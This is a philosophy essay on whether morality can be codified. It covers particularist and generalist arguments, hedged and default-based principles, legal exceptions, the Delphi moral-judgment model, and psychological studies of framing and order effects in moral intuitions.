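Supervenience guarantees a true list of all the right acts, but neither generalists nor particularists count such a list as a principle, and the list may not follow any pattern short enough to write down. If situations differ only in 20 features, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations. Labelling each situation "right" or "wrong" gives 2 to the power of 1,048,576 possible lists of verdicts. Statements that are 10,000 binary digits long, roughly half a page of text, can describe at most 2 to the power of 10,000 of these lists, so almost none of the lists can be summarised in half a page. Supervenience guarantees that one of the lists is correct, but gives no reason to think it is one of the few with a short summary.

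### Learning moral words from examples

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think the way people learn moral words provides that reason. Children hear adults call a limited number of acts right or wrong, then use the words for acts that nobody has discussed with them. If the correct verdicts followed no pattern, someone who had learned the verdicts for 1,000 of the million situations above would have to guess the rest, and would agree with other people about new cases only by chance. But people who have learned from different examples often agree about new ones, so the examples must have something in common that people can learn to recognise.

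*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* emphasises how much moral judgments depend on non-moral information. Suppose we learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the act wrong. Further non-moral facts can change that verdict. If we then hear that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, we decide that it was right. If we later hear that many more people died as a result, we judge it wrong again.

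McDowell had already considered how people learn from so few examples. He agrees that this is remarkable, but he thinks it becomes even more puzzling if the pupil has to arrive at a universal formula, because the teacher can't state the formula and the pupil would have to guess it. He prefers to say that, among people with a common human nature and way of life, teaching by example makes pupils sensitive to new similarities.

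This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that pupils learn a formula and consult it, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument requires only that there is a pattern for pupils to become sensitive to. McDowell could answer that the pattern is kindness itself, which can't be described in non-moral terms. But a pupil can detect kindness only through what people say and do. The pupil's brain has a finite number of parts, so there is presumably a finite, though perhaps extremely long, description of how it gets from those words and movements to a verdict.

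That makes it hard to believe that people's moral judgments follow no pattern. It doesn't show that right acts follow one, since people's judgments may be mistaken, and people who disagree may be following different patterns. People's agreement may also be limited to familiar kinds of cases.

According to Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith also draw the stronger conclusion that the basic moral principles are conceptual truths, which people must accept to be competent at moral thought. McKeever and Ridge also defend principles, but they reject this view and don't think an analysis of moral concepts can settle the dispute with particularists.

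### McKeever and Ridge on practical wisdom

McKeever and Ridge start from a claim most particularists accept, that people sometimes know a particular act is right. Because people can notice only so much, this knowledge must depend on a limited number of facts, which we could in principle list. As Leibowitz (2008) reconstructs the argument in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, the next step is that any other act with those features will also be right, provided that nothing in the situation prevents the features from being reasons and there are no other moral reasons to consider. The proviso is meant to make the principle hold without exception even if reasons are holistic.

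Leibowitz doubts that this is a genuine moral principle. Because the proviso excludes anything that might change the verdict, the statement seems to amount to little more than supervenience. If McKeever and Ridge could replace the proviso with a list of the facts it excludes, they would have a much more informative principle.

They argue that practical wisdom should make it possible to state the exceptions in full. A practically wise person can judge correctly what is right in a new situation, given complete information about it. To do so, the person has to check for facts that could be reasons and facts that could defeat those reasons. Nobody could do this if the possible reasons and defeaters were endless, so there must be a finite and fairly small number of each.

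Schroeder agrees that anyone who isn't a sceptic has to allow some moral knowledge, but not that they have to believe someone could judge correctly in every new situation. He finds McKeever and Ridge more convincing when they appeal to people's responses to fiction, where readers do judge unfamiliar circumstances.

His deeper objection is based on reasons for belief. McKeever and Ridge allow that anything can be evidence for anything, and that almost anything can defeat that evidence. Wet pavement is evidence that it has rained, unless a street cleaner has just gone past or a pipe has burst. Nobody could list every such exception, yet people often know that it has rained. If they can know this without a short list of possible reasons and defeaters, it isn't clear why moral knowledge should require one.

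McKeever and Ridge could reply that the wise person, unlike someone looking at a wet street, has to be reliable in every situation. But that reply relies on the assumption Schroeder questioned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some particularists think moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in completely new situations. This more modest wisdom would explain why people manage well enough in ordinary life but have argued for decades about trolley problems.

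Dancy says a virtuous person brings to a new situation only a "contentless ability to discern what matters where it matters". McKeever and Ridge think that judgment without principles would be much less reliable than judgment guided by them, in part because people are tempted to make exceptions for themselves. They also think people should revise their principles when new considerations come up. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what guides the revision. If it is a contentless ability, McKeever and Ridge are relying on the same ability they distrust in Dancy's account. If it is a higher principle, people may need to revise that principle too.

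### Patterns that nobody can state

A chess master often sees a good move at once, without working through any rules. McKeever and Ridge argue that even expert players follow rules, though sophisticated ones. If so, we can't conclude that moral judgment follows no pattern just because a good person seems simply to see what to do. A pattern can be learned without anyone having stated it, as when a neural network, a type of computer program, learns from examples.

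The offensive joke is a small example. Let *f* be 1 if a remark is funny and 0 if it isn't, and let *o* be 1 if it is offensive and 0 if it isn't. A network could first calculate *h*, the larger of *f* + *o* − 1 and 0, and then the score 3*f* − 5*o* − 3*h*. Since *h* is 1 only when the remark is both funny and offensive, this gives the same scores as the interactive model, in which offensiveness cancels humour.

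A training program can find weights such as 3, −5 and −3 without anyone choosing them. It can start with random weights, compare the resulting scores with people's verdicts on sample remarks, and repeatedly change each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. We can read the finished rule from the weights when there are only two features, but usually not when there are billions of weights. Even then, the network is still a finite rule that a machine can apply.

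McDowell is right that a learner doesn't have to guess a universal formula to judge new cases. But training works only if the examples have something in common with those cases, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim. A neural network that always gave the right verdict would make morality codifiable in a limited sense, because its weights would be a finite rule. It would not be a moral theory of the kind Kant or Mill wanted unless someone could also explain why its verdicts were right.

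In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues published tests of Delphi, a language model they had trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments from people in the United States. It predicted judgments about unseen cases better than general-purpose models without this training. Its outputs also changed with the details of a case. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. But it had limited knowledge of other cultures and reproduced common social biases. The results are evidence that many everyday verdicts follow a learnable pattern, but not that the verdicts are correct or that the pattern extends to cases unlike those in the training data. They also don't refute shapelessness, because the cases were described in ordinary English, which is full of words like "betray" and "bully" that already contain a moral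 judgment. Delphi is much smaller than the leading language models of 2026, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what a network could learn.

### Writing down part of morality

Some moral rules may have no exceptions even if no set of rules covers every case. In *Virtue, Rule-Following, and Absolute Prohibitions*, Reid (2018) accepts that some right acts are "irreducibly particular", meaning that no rule explains why they are right, but argues that virtue ethics can still support absolute prohibitions. On his view, torture is always wrong because it involves intending someone else's intense pain, which no virtuous person would do.

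Reid's test for prohibited acts is whether we can condemn them without knowing why someone did them. If someone confesses to abusing children, we don't wait to hear whether it was part of a plan to do good. If we hear that forty people have died in an attack on a village, we are upset, but our judgment depends on whether the attackers were reckless or were doing all they could to limit civilian deaths in a war. Reid's examples of prohibited acts range from genocide to jumping a queue and singing along at the opera.

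It is easy to invent a case in which singing along at the opera would prevent a nuclear war. Reid replies that ethics should be about the world we live in, where such acts don't prevent such disasters. This is a reasonable defence of the prohibitions as rules for actual people, but not as a moral theory that is supposed to be true in every possible case, since Reid accepts that how the world works, rather than logic, makes these acts impermissible. The prohibitions also leave many ordinary decisions open, such as whether to stop for the stranger in the snow.

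## Principles that allow for exceptions

Few moral principles are as firm as a ban on torture. Most people who believe that lying is wrong, for example, also think some lies are fine, and they don't conclude that the principle is false. We treat many other generalisations this way. An albino raven refutes "every raven is black", but hardly anyone thinks it refutes "ravens are black". In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen argues that a moral principle can also have exceptions and still explain why particular acts are wrong. Philosophers who agree with him disagree about what makes a case an exception and how much to leave to judgment.

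W. D. Ross held that there is always a reason against lying, but that other reasons can outweigh it, and he left people to judge when they do. This fits a lie that saves a life, which most people would still rather not have to tell. It fits less well with the board game Diplomacy, which is only fun if the players constantly lie to each other. A player who deceives an ally doesn't seem to have done anything even slightly wrong. There also doesn't seem to be even a weak reason to tell the truth to a death squad agent hunting for your daughter. In these cases, the usual reason against lying seems to be absent rather than outweighed.

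If lying sometimes doesn't count against an act, Ross's principle about lying is false, because he claimed that it always does. He seems to have given up another principle for a similar reason. In a later book he used cases of vicious pleasure to argue that pleasure isn't good in itself, and apparently concluded that people have no duty to promote their own pleasure. Väyrynen points out that this conclusion follows only if the duty could not allow exceptions for vicious pleasures.

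### Holton's "that's it" clause

In his half of Cullity and Holton's paper, Richard Holton accepts that every amended principle will have a new exception, so no finite set of principles yields every true moral verdict. But he thinks each verdict may still follow from some principle.

The difficulty is that in deductive logic, new information never cancels a conclusion. If "this is a killing" and "killing is always wrong" entail that an act is wrong, they still entail it when we learn that the killer was defending himself. Holton's solution is to add a clause and a premise:

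- This is a killing.
- If an act is a killing, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
- That's it.
- So you shouldn't do this.

The premise "that's it" means that no other true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the principles in the argument. A principle supersedes another if it applies to a narrower class of acts and gives an incompatible verdict. For example, "you may kill in self-defence" supersedes the principle against killing. If the killer was defending himself, the premise is false and the argument fails, but the principle against killing can still be true.

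Holton points out that other theories need a similar premise. A utilitarian who has listed the pleasures and pains each act would cause can't conclude anything until they add that the list is complete.

Timothy Williamson raised the worry that the "that's it" clause makes every principle true, including "if an act is a killing, and that's it, you should do it". To refute this principle, we need a killing that nothing supersedes and that you shouldn't do. But we can always construct a superseding principle by adding an idle condition to a true one, as in "if an act is a killing and grass is green, you shouldn't do it". The absurd principle would then never apply, so no case could refute it. Holton replies that a statement with an idle condition isn't a moral principle, though he admits that the details aren't obvious.

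Holton's clause leaves a lot to judgment, because someone has to decide whether anything else about the case matters. He accepts this. He thinks principles are of little use for discovering the right act and serve mainly to justify a verdict.

### Privileged conditions and striped tigers

Mark Lance and Margaret Little also think that moral generalisations can be true despite exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they interpret "lying is wrong" as the claim that lying is wrong in privileged or normal conditions. Conditions may not be privileged when a murderer is at the door, or when people are playing a game in which deception is part of the fun. The principle about lying has no point in the game, so no rival principle has to supersede it. Lance and Little's proposal therefore seems to allow more kinds of exception than Holton's.

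Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that a claim about what is normal doesn't imply any definite frequency. In a country terrorised by death squads, most lies might be told to protect people from the squads, but lying could still be wrong in normal conditions. So we can't find out which conditions are normal by counting cases. We need some idea of why lying is wrong, and the generalisation that lying is wrong in normal conditions doesn't include one.

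Ravi Thakral compares moral principles to generics, which are general statements like "tigers have stripes" that don't specify how many tigers have them. Some generics allow many more exceptions than others. "Mosquitoes have wings" holds for nearly all mosquitoes, while "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true even though most of them don't. "In chess, bishops move diagonally" has no exceptions. Thakral suggests that moral principles vary in the same way. "Pleasure is good" may have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong", and a principle against torturing babies for fun may have none.

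Comparing moral principles to generics makes it less puzzling that people can learn and use principles with exceptions, since even children can do this with generics about tigers. But a true generic can be a poor guide to a particular case. Even if it is true that mosquitoes carry a virus, it would be a mistake to assume that the one on your arm has it. To apply "stealing is wrong" to a particular theft, we need to know which kind of generic it is and what distinguishes its exceptions.

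### Väyrynen's hedged principles

Väyrynen tries to supply this missing explanation. If an act being a lie is a reason against it, we can ask why it is a reason. He calls the answer the reason's normative basis, and illustrates it with two simple theories. Lying is wrong on the first theory because it undermines useful practices such as trusting people's word, and on the second because the hearer is owed the truth.

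His hedged principle is roughly that the fact that an act is a lie is always a reason against it, provided that the act has whatever property makes lying a reason against an act. The principle doesn't specify this property, which is left to the correct theory to identify. A lie is an exception when it lacks the property.

The theory that lying is wrong because it damages trust and the theory that it is wrong because people are owed the truth can both permit lying in the game Diplomacy. On the first theory, lies told in the game are harmless if they don't make the players less trusting elsewhere. On the second, the players aren't owed the truth because they agreed to a game that involves lying. The theories can disagree when someone tells a dying relative a comforting lie that nobody will ever discover. The lie doesn't damage trust, so the first theory implies that nothing counts against it.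 The second implies that something does, if dying people are owed the truth.

Knowing why a reason holds can also help with exceptions to exceptions. A promise made under threat usually gives no reason to keep it. But if you threaten a would-be murderer until he promises to leave his victim alone, he seems to have a reason to keep it. A principle with the fixed exception "unless the promise was made under threat" gets this case wrong. Väyrynen can say that this threat does not remove whatever makes promises binding.

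Particularists may object that the duty to keep promises has no single normative basis. Perhaps some promises are binding because it is irrational to abandon a commitment for no good reason, and others because they give the recipient a right. Väyrynen replies that "promises ought to be kept" would then express two principles, each with its own basis. That is reasonable if there are only two kinds of promise. But if almost every promise needed its own principle, the principles would amount to a list of cases, and Väyrynen doesn't claim to have proved in advance that this can't happen.

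### "Lying is wrong except when it isn't"

A critic might say that all principles that allow for exceptions amount to "lying is wrong except when it isn't". That statement is true whatever one thinks about lying, so it can't explain why any lie is wrong. Väyrynen agrees in *Reasons and Moral Principles* that a principle with such an empty hedge would explain nothing.

Holton can answer that "that's it" is often false. It means that no relevant fact has been left out, and people often reject a moral argument because one has. But this shows only that his arguments have content, and someone could still complain that his principles don't specify which facts would be relevant.

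Väyrynen has a better answer. Even before we specify the property that makes lying count against an act, his principle implies that there is a single such property, and that a lie is an exception because it lacks it. Most particularists would deny that. Once we specify the property, the principle also has implications for new cases. For example, if inequality is bad because it is unfair, inequality that doesn't result from any unfairness may not be bad at all.

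However, the more informative a hedged principle is, the easier it is to refute. If lying is wrong only because it damages trust, there is no moral objection to the undiscovered lie to the dying relative, and many people will find that hard to accept. "Lying is wrong when the hearer is owed the truth" is much harder to refute, but mainly because people have to use moral judgment to decide what a hearer is owed. Hooker's rule about disasters raised the same difficulty.

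Väyrynen also argues that a fact can be a reason because of a deeper one. He is replying to the objection that if lying is wrong because it damages trust, then only the damage to trust is really wrong. In his example, taken from an R.E.M. song, the fact that you would waste another year in Rockville is a reason not to go back there, even though it is a reason only because wasting a year would be bad for you.

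### A promise and a drowning child

Holton keeps deductive logic and adds a premise. The philosopher John Horty instead uses a logic in which new information can cancel a conclusion. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), he bases reasons on defaults, which are rules that support a conclusion unless something defeats them.

Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you see a child drowning in a pond. If you rescue the child, you will miss lunch. Knoks, in *Moral Principles*, works through almost the same case with a simplified version of Horty's logic. It has two defaults:

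- **Promise:** if you promised to meet your friend, meet your friend.
- **Rescue:** if a child is drowning, rescue the child.

The facts trigger both defaults, but you can't act on both. The logic selects the one with the higher priority. We give Rescue a higher priority than Promise, so you ought to save the child. The promise still counts as a reason, which may be why you owe your friend an apology.

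Now suppose you notice that a lifeguard has already reached the child. We can allow for this by adding a hedge to Rescue: "unless someone else is already saving the child". The new fact then undercuts Rescue, so that default no longer provides any reason. An undercut default can't outweigh anything, so you ought to go to lunch after all. If we add a similar hedge to Promise and you remember that your friend threatened you into promising, Promise is undercut too.

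| Facts | What happens to the defaults | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| You promised | Promise applies | Meet your friend |
| A child is also drowning | Rescue outweighs Promise | Save the child |
| A lifeguard has also reached the child | Rescue is undercut | Meet your friend |
| Your friend also threatened you | Both are undercut | No duty to do either |

Each row adds a fact without removing any, but the conclusion changes every time.

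In Knoks's version, whoever builds the model chooses the priorities separately for each situation, so giving Rescue priority here doesn't mean that helping people always matters more than keeping promises. If the child had only dropped a sandal in the pond, the priorities might be reversed. Horty's own theory allows further defaults to determine the priorities, so we could add one such as "if a life is at stake, rescue comes first". But these defaults can conflict too. If your friend will die without the medicine you are bringing to lunch, a life also depends on keeping your promise. Horty's logic determines what follows from a set of priorities, but somebody still has to decide at least some of them, as with Ross's duties.

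Ties are also a problem for the simplified logic. Suppose two children are drowning, you can save only one, and the defaults for saving them are equally strong. Knoks's definitions imply that each default defeats the other, so you have no duty to save either child. Most people would say that you may choose which child to save, but must save one.

We could also reach the right verdict about lunch without priorities, by adding a hedge to the first default: "meet your friend, unless a child is drowning". Knoks proves that for every model that settles conflicts by priority, there is another that uses only hedges and yields the same reasons and duties. Ross's view and the view that principles have built-in exceptions may therefore be more similar than they seem. But the hedges have to mention every consideration that would override the default, so they may become very long.

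### Exceptions in law

Lawmakers face a similar problem, because they have to write rules before they know all the cases. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that laws are general, but on some subjects no general statement is correct in every case. When a law's wording covers a case the lawmaker overlooked, Aristotle thought a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done. He called this correction equity, and compared it to the lead rulers that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone. His example in the *Rhetoric* is a man who hits someone while wearing a ring. The wording of a law against wounding people with iron may cover this blow, but Aristotle thought the man had not really committed that crime.

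In 1958, H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to roller skates or toy cars, and officials have to decide such cases. Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even when its wording seems clear. He imagined local patriots who want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is certainly a vehicle, but on its pedestal it won't run anyone over or disturb the peace. Väyrynen attributes the war memorial example to Hart, but it originated with Fuller.

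An ambulance driving to an injured walker is a different kind of exception. The purpose of the rule applies to it, because it brings noise and danger into the park, but saving a life matters more. The ambulance therefore resembles a lie that saves a life, while the memorial resembles a lie in Diplomacy. A judge can allow the memorial knowing only what the rule is for, but must also weigh a quiet park against a life to allow the ambulance.

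People may disagree about a rule's purpose. If the park rule is meant to keep the park beautiful as well as safe, an ugly memorial might defeat its purpose. The same question arises when we try to fill in the blank in Väyrynen's principles. A court or legislature has the authority to settle it for the park rule, but nobody has that authority over morality.

Holton thinks his clause explains how courts treat precedents. A court justifies its decision by citing facts and rules, and later courts must follow the decision unless they can show that their case is relevantly different. On Holton's account, the first decision contained an unstated "that's it", and a later court that departs from the decision denies that this clause holds in the new case. He also uses the clause to explain the legal maxim that the exception proves the rule in the cases not excepted. For example, a sign that allows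 bicycles in the park on Sundays implies that they are banned on other days.

### Should people rely on imperfect principles?

A principle that fails as a standard of right action may still be a good guide. Many particularists doubt this. Väyrynen cites David McNaughton's *Moral Vision* (1988) for the view that people should abstain from moral principles. Particularists worry that someone who relies on principles will look only for the features those principles mention, and so become lazy or rigid. For example, someone who visits a sick friend because "people should visit the sick" may not notice that the friend wants to sleep. Väyrynen thinks particularists have offered too little evidence that this problem is common, and cites a 2015 paper in which Zamzow argues that the empirical evidence counts against them.

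Brad Hooker replies that shared principles help people to trust each other and coordinate their plans. If you lend a neighbour your car and they promise to return it by Friday, you can arrange a trip for Saturday. You would be less confident if you knew that the neighbour decided case by case whether to keep a promise. A particularist could answer that a good person will return the car because they notice that you are relying on them. That may be enough between friends, but strangers know much less about each other's characters and can more easily find out whether they accept the same principle.

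McKeever and Ridge's argument about special pleading supports Hooker's view. Suppose someone makes 100 promises and ought to break five of them. If they keep all 100, they make five mistakes. If they judge each promise separately, they may recognise all five exceptions but wrongly excuse themselves from one in ten of the other 95, making nine or ten mistakes. The false principle "always keep your promises" is then the better guide, provided the mistakes are equally serious.

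Someone who keeps every promise could make a terrible mistake, since keeping one of them might mean leaving a child to drown. "Keep your promises except in an emergency" avoids that mistake and still leaves little room for excuses. "Keep your promises unless something more important comes up" is probably closer to the truth about when to keep them, but it is much easier to abuse, because people can easily persuade themselves that what they would rather do is more important. Holton's clause, which allows for exceptions when there is a further relevant fact, has the same weakness as a guide, since people are tempted to find such a fact whenever a promise becomes inconvenient.

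McNaughton's advice to do without principles is hardest to follow for people whose judgment is still poor. Particularists can reply that experience teaches people which features of a situation may matter. But Väyrynen doubts that this is enough to guide them in unfamiliar situations, where they most need help.

He also thinks people can rely on a principle without consciously applying it. Accepting a principle of honesty may consist partly in a settled tendency to notice when one is about to mislead someone. Some principles also require attention to detail. Onora O'Neill gives the example of the principle that teachers should set work suited to each student's ability. A teacher can't follow it without finding out what each student can do.

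## What experiments show about context and moral judgment

Generalists and particularists agree that good moral judgment responds to the details that matter and ignores the rest. Psychologists have tested how well people do this. In an experiment published in 1996, Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron varied one detail that matters and one that doesn't.

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) describes an experiment in which subjects read about Nick, who is selling a Mazda from a year in which a third of the cars break down at 50,000 miles. The buyer, Kathy, asks which year had the defect, and Nick lies to her. Subjects rated how immoral the lie was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Many people think friends owe each other more honesty, so the relationship may well matter morally. Half of the subjects began with the stranger and half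 with the friend, which has no bearing on how bad the lie is. Yet 88% of those who began with the stranger rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who began with the friend.

Most people in both groups treated friendship as relevant, but the order of the stories also affected their answers. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery makes a similar distinction within a single case, between target content, which bears on the philosophical question, and superficial content, such as the make of Nick's car, which doesn't. Dancy's holism is about target content, so a judgment that changes with the order of two stories doesn't support it.

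### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether professional philosophers avoid order effects when judging moral cases. Their runaway-boxcar cases included Switch, a version of Thomson's bystander case, and Push, a version of Footbridge. People tend to condemn Push whichever case they read first. They tend to approve of Switch if they read it first, but if they read it after Push, they tend to condemn it to match their judgment of Push. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected non-philosophers.

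The order of the cases also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. Schwitzgebel reported in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of cases favored the same response as the order of the first, the figures were 70% and 28%. He suggested that part of philosophers' skill was finding principles to justify judgments they had reached for other reasons. If so, a fit between someone's principles and judgments would be weaker evidence for both than reflective equilibrium assumes.

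This result didn't hold up in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's larger study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015). They questioned 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

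The effect on judgments about cases did appear again. Some participants read Push, and others read Drop, in which the bystander uses a lever to drop the victim into the boxcar's path. The table shows the percentage of all participants who rated their two cases as morally equivalent.

| Cases | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

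Professors specialising in ethics did no better. Among them, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The order also affected philosophers who said they had held a stable opinion about the trolley problem before the experiment.

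*Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, by Kauppinen, defends ethicists' use of thought experiments against such findings. One reason for caution about the findings is that participants in the reflection group typically spent 98 seconds on the first case, while Rawls's considered judgments are supposed to survive much longer reflection. Philosophers also usually think about a case alongside many others. But a defender of expertise still has to explain why years of earlier reflection didn't help the people who reported stable opinions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found the result surprising, and doubted that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson would change her answer depending on the order of the cases.

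The order of the cases affected some judgments much more than others. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The rating of Push changed only from 5.5 to 5.2. This matters for the earlier arguments because a principle that permits turning the trolley relies on the less stable judgment. The judgment that the surgeon in Transplant must not kill may be closer in stability to the judgment about Push, but these experiments didn't test it.

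Judgments about Thomson's Loop case may be especially vulnerable to the order in which cases are presented. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Otsuka quoted his own 2008 suggestion that philosophers might have condemned turning the trolley in looping cases if they had first met such a case alongside Footbridge instead of the original trolley case. A 2012 experiment by Shen-yi Liao and colleagues, included in Demaree-Cotton's survey of the evidence, fits his suggestion. Among subjects who had just read Footbridge, 56% denied that it was permissible to turn the trolley in Loop, compared with 34% of those who had just read Switch. However, Schwitzgebel replied to Otsuka that he and Cushman had looked briefly at published papers on the trolley problem and found no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the authors' conclusions.

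### Lives saved and lives lost

Wording can have a similar effect. In a 1996 study, Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that people were more likely to agree with diverting a trolley when the question mentioned saving five people than when it mentioned killing one. According to Demaree-Cotton, all the subjects knew that five people would live and one would die.

The best-known example comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In 1981, they asked subjects to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. The first would save 200 of them, while the second had a one in three chance of saving everyone and a two in three chance of saving nobody. 72% chose the first. Other subjects read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second offered a one in three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of them chose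 the first programme, although its outcome was the same.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave participants similar problems. When the first problem mentioned how many would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when it mentioned how many would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%.

Some of these people may have answered sensibly. The psychologist David Mandel suggested that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, so the two descriptions would mean different things. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second problem each participant read, since the wording was the same, but answers to that problem were closer to an even split. They also thought experts would have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

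Philosophers may be less susceptible to some other changes in wording. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, Carl can save five swimmers from a shark by making loud noises, but the shark will then kill a fisherman swimming in between. Laypeople were more willing to say Carl should do this when the question mentioned saving the swimmers than when it mentioned killing the fisherman. The wording had no significant effect on the philosophers in this case, but the wording of the disease problem still affected them. Across all five cases, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann later conceded that the philosophers' advantage in the shark case would not be significant either after correcting for testing several effects.

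These are a few striking examples, and striking results are easier to publish. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants in total, that described the same moral choice in positive or negative terms. In studies that gave each description to a different group, the average difference between the groups was 0.50 standard deviations, which fell to 0.22 after an adjustment for the tendency to publish positive results. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.22 means that the average person in one group gives a higher rating than about 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect. So the typical effect is real but much smaller than the disease problem suggests.

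### How many judgments would change?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has argued that framing effects like these make moral intuitions too unreliable to trust without independent support. Demaree-Cotton replied that the important question is how often framing changes a judgment. If 90% of people approve of an act under one wording and 20% under another, she reasoned, the wording determines the answers of 70% of people and leaves 30% unchanged. By this measure, framing left 78% of judgments unchanged in the Mazda experiment, and an average of about 80% across thirty statistically significant effects.

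Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief isn't justified if it has a 45% chance of being false. Demaree-Cotton thought 80% stability might be good enough, at least as a starting point. She also expected framing to have less effect on strongly held, everyday moral beliefs than on strange dilemmas; a small change in wording seems unlikely to change anyone's mind about torturing a child, for example.

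But 80% is probably too high, because comparing two groups can't show how many individuals would change their answers. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve under the first wording and 40 of 100 similar people approve under the second. Both rows below produce those totals.

| Approve under both | First wording only | Second wording only | Neither | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
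| 30 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Demaree-Cotton's method gives the smallest possible number of changed answers, because it assumes that everyone who changes does so in the same direction, as in the first row. If some people change in the opposite direction, the same 20-point gap means that more answers depend on the wording.

McDonald and colleagues also argue that a difference between groups does not establish the chance that framing determined a particular person's judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, avoided this problem by presenting the same people with different versions of a case. They tested four kinds of framing and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence that moral judgments are unreliable. A weakness of this design is that people who notice that two versions describe the same case may try to answer consistently.

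In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem, the gap between two groups of philosophers given different wordings was 47 percentage points, so at most 53% of their answers would have been the same under either wording. Demaree-Cotton left out such studies because they ask people to choose a course of action rather than to evaluate it morally. The distinction is fair, but philosophers would presumably base a choice between public health programmes on their moral views.

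Several influences may also act on the same judgment. If each of three independent influences had a 20% chance of determining someone's answer, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton considers this worry and notes that nobody had studied how different framings combine. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even when framing leaves a verdict unchanged, it can change how strongly people hold the intuition. This is a problem for Weatherson's proposal that a theory should agree with our strong intuitions in particular, since wording may have made some of them strong.

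### When the relationship changes

People can judge the same act differently in different relationships without being confused. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* (2025) summarises research on these differences. People think it is worse to abuse a relative than a friend or colleague, and they may consider it gravely wrong to refuse to help a family member but acceptable for a seller to refuse to help a customer. Yet they are more tolerant of a parent who makes cruel remarks about someone's weight than of a colleague who does so. Closeness alone can't explain these judgments, because it makes the abuse seem worse but the remarks more acceptable.

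Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, offer a better explanation. They asked 423 people in the United States how much they expect relationships, such as those between siblings, housemates and romantic partners, to serve four functions: care, hierarchy, reciprocity (keeping favours roughly even) and mating. People expect siblings, for instance, to look after each other more than they expect them to keep an exact account of favours.

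A further 1,320 people then judged how wrong various acts would be in particular relationships. The first group's expectations predicted these judgments very accurately, and better than genetic relatedness, social closeness or how much the two people depend on each other. People judged an act more harshly when it weakened several functions than when its harm was confined to one. The paper originally stated the reverse, and Earp and colleagues published a correction in 2024.

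These findings fit Ross's view that relationships create special duties. They are also compatible with an exceptionless principle, "Don't undermine what your relationship is for", which would imply different verdicts about siblings and customers. Particularists could reply that someone still has to judge what each relationship is for. But the predictions were accurate, which is further evidence for Jackson, Pettit and Smith's claim that moral judgments follow learnable patterns, at least among people in one country judging familiar relationships.

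A utilitarian might also accept the psychological findings but reject the norms they describe. On that view, a sibling's need matters no more than a stranger's, except insofar as families and friendships work better when people give each other priority. The experiment shows that people treat relationships as relevant, but deciding whether they should requires moral argument.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

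An act may also seem wrong because of how many other people would like to do it. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues discuss fishermen who can buy a more powerful hook. One person can use it to catch more fish without leaving anyone worse off, but if too many people use it, the fish die out and everyone loses. Levine and colleagues call this a threshold problem, which differs from cases in which each additional person causes some harm.

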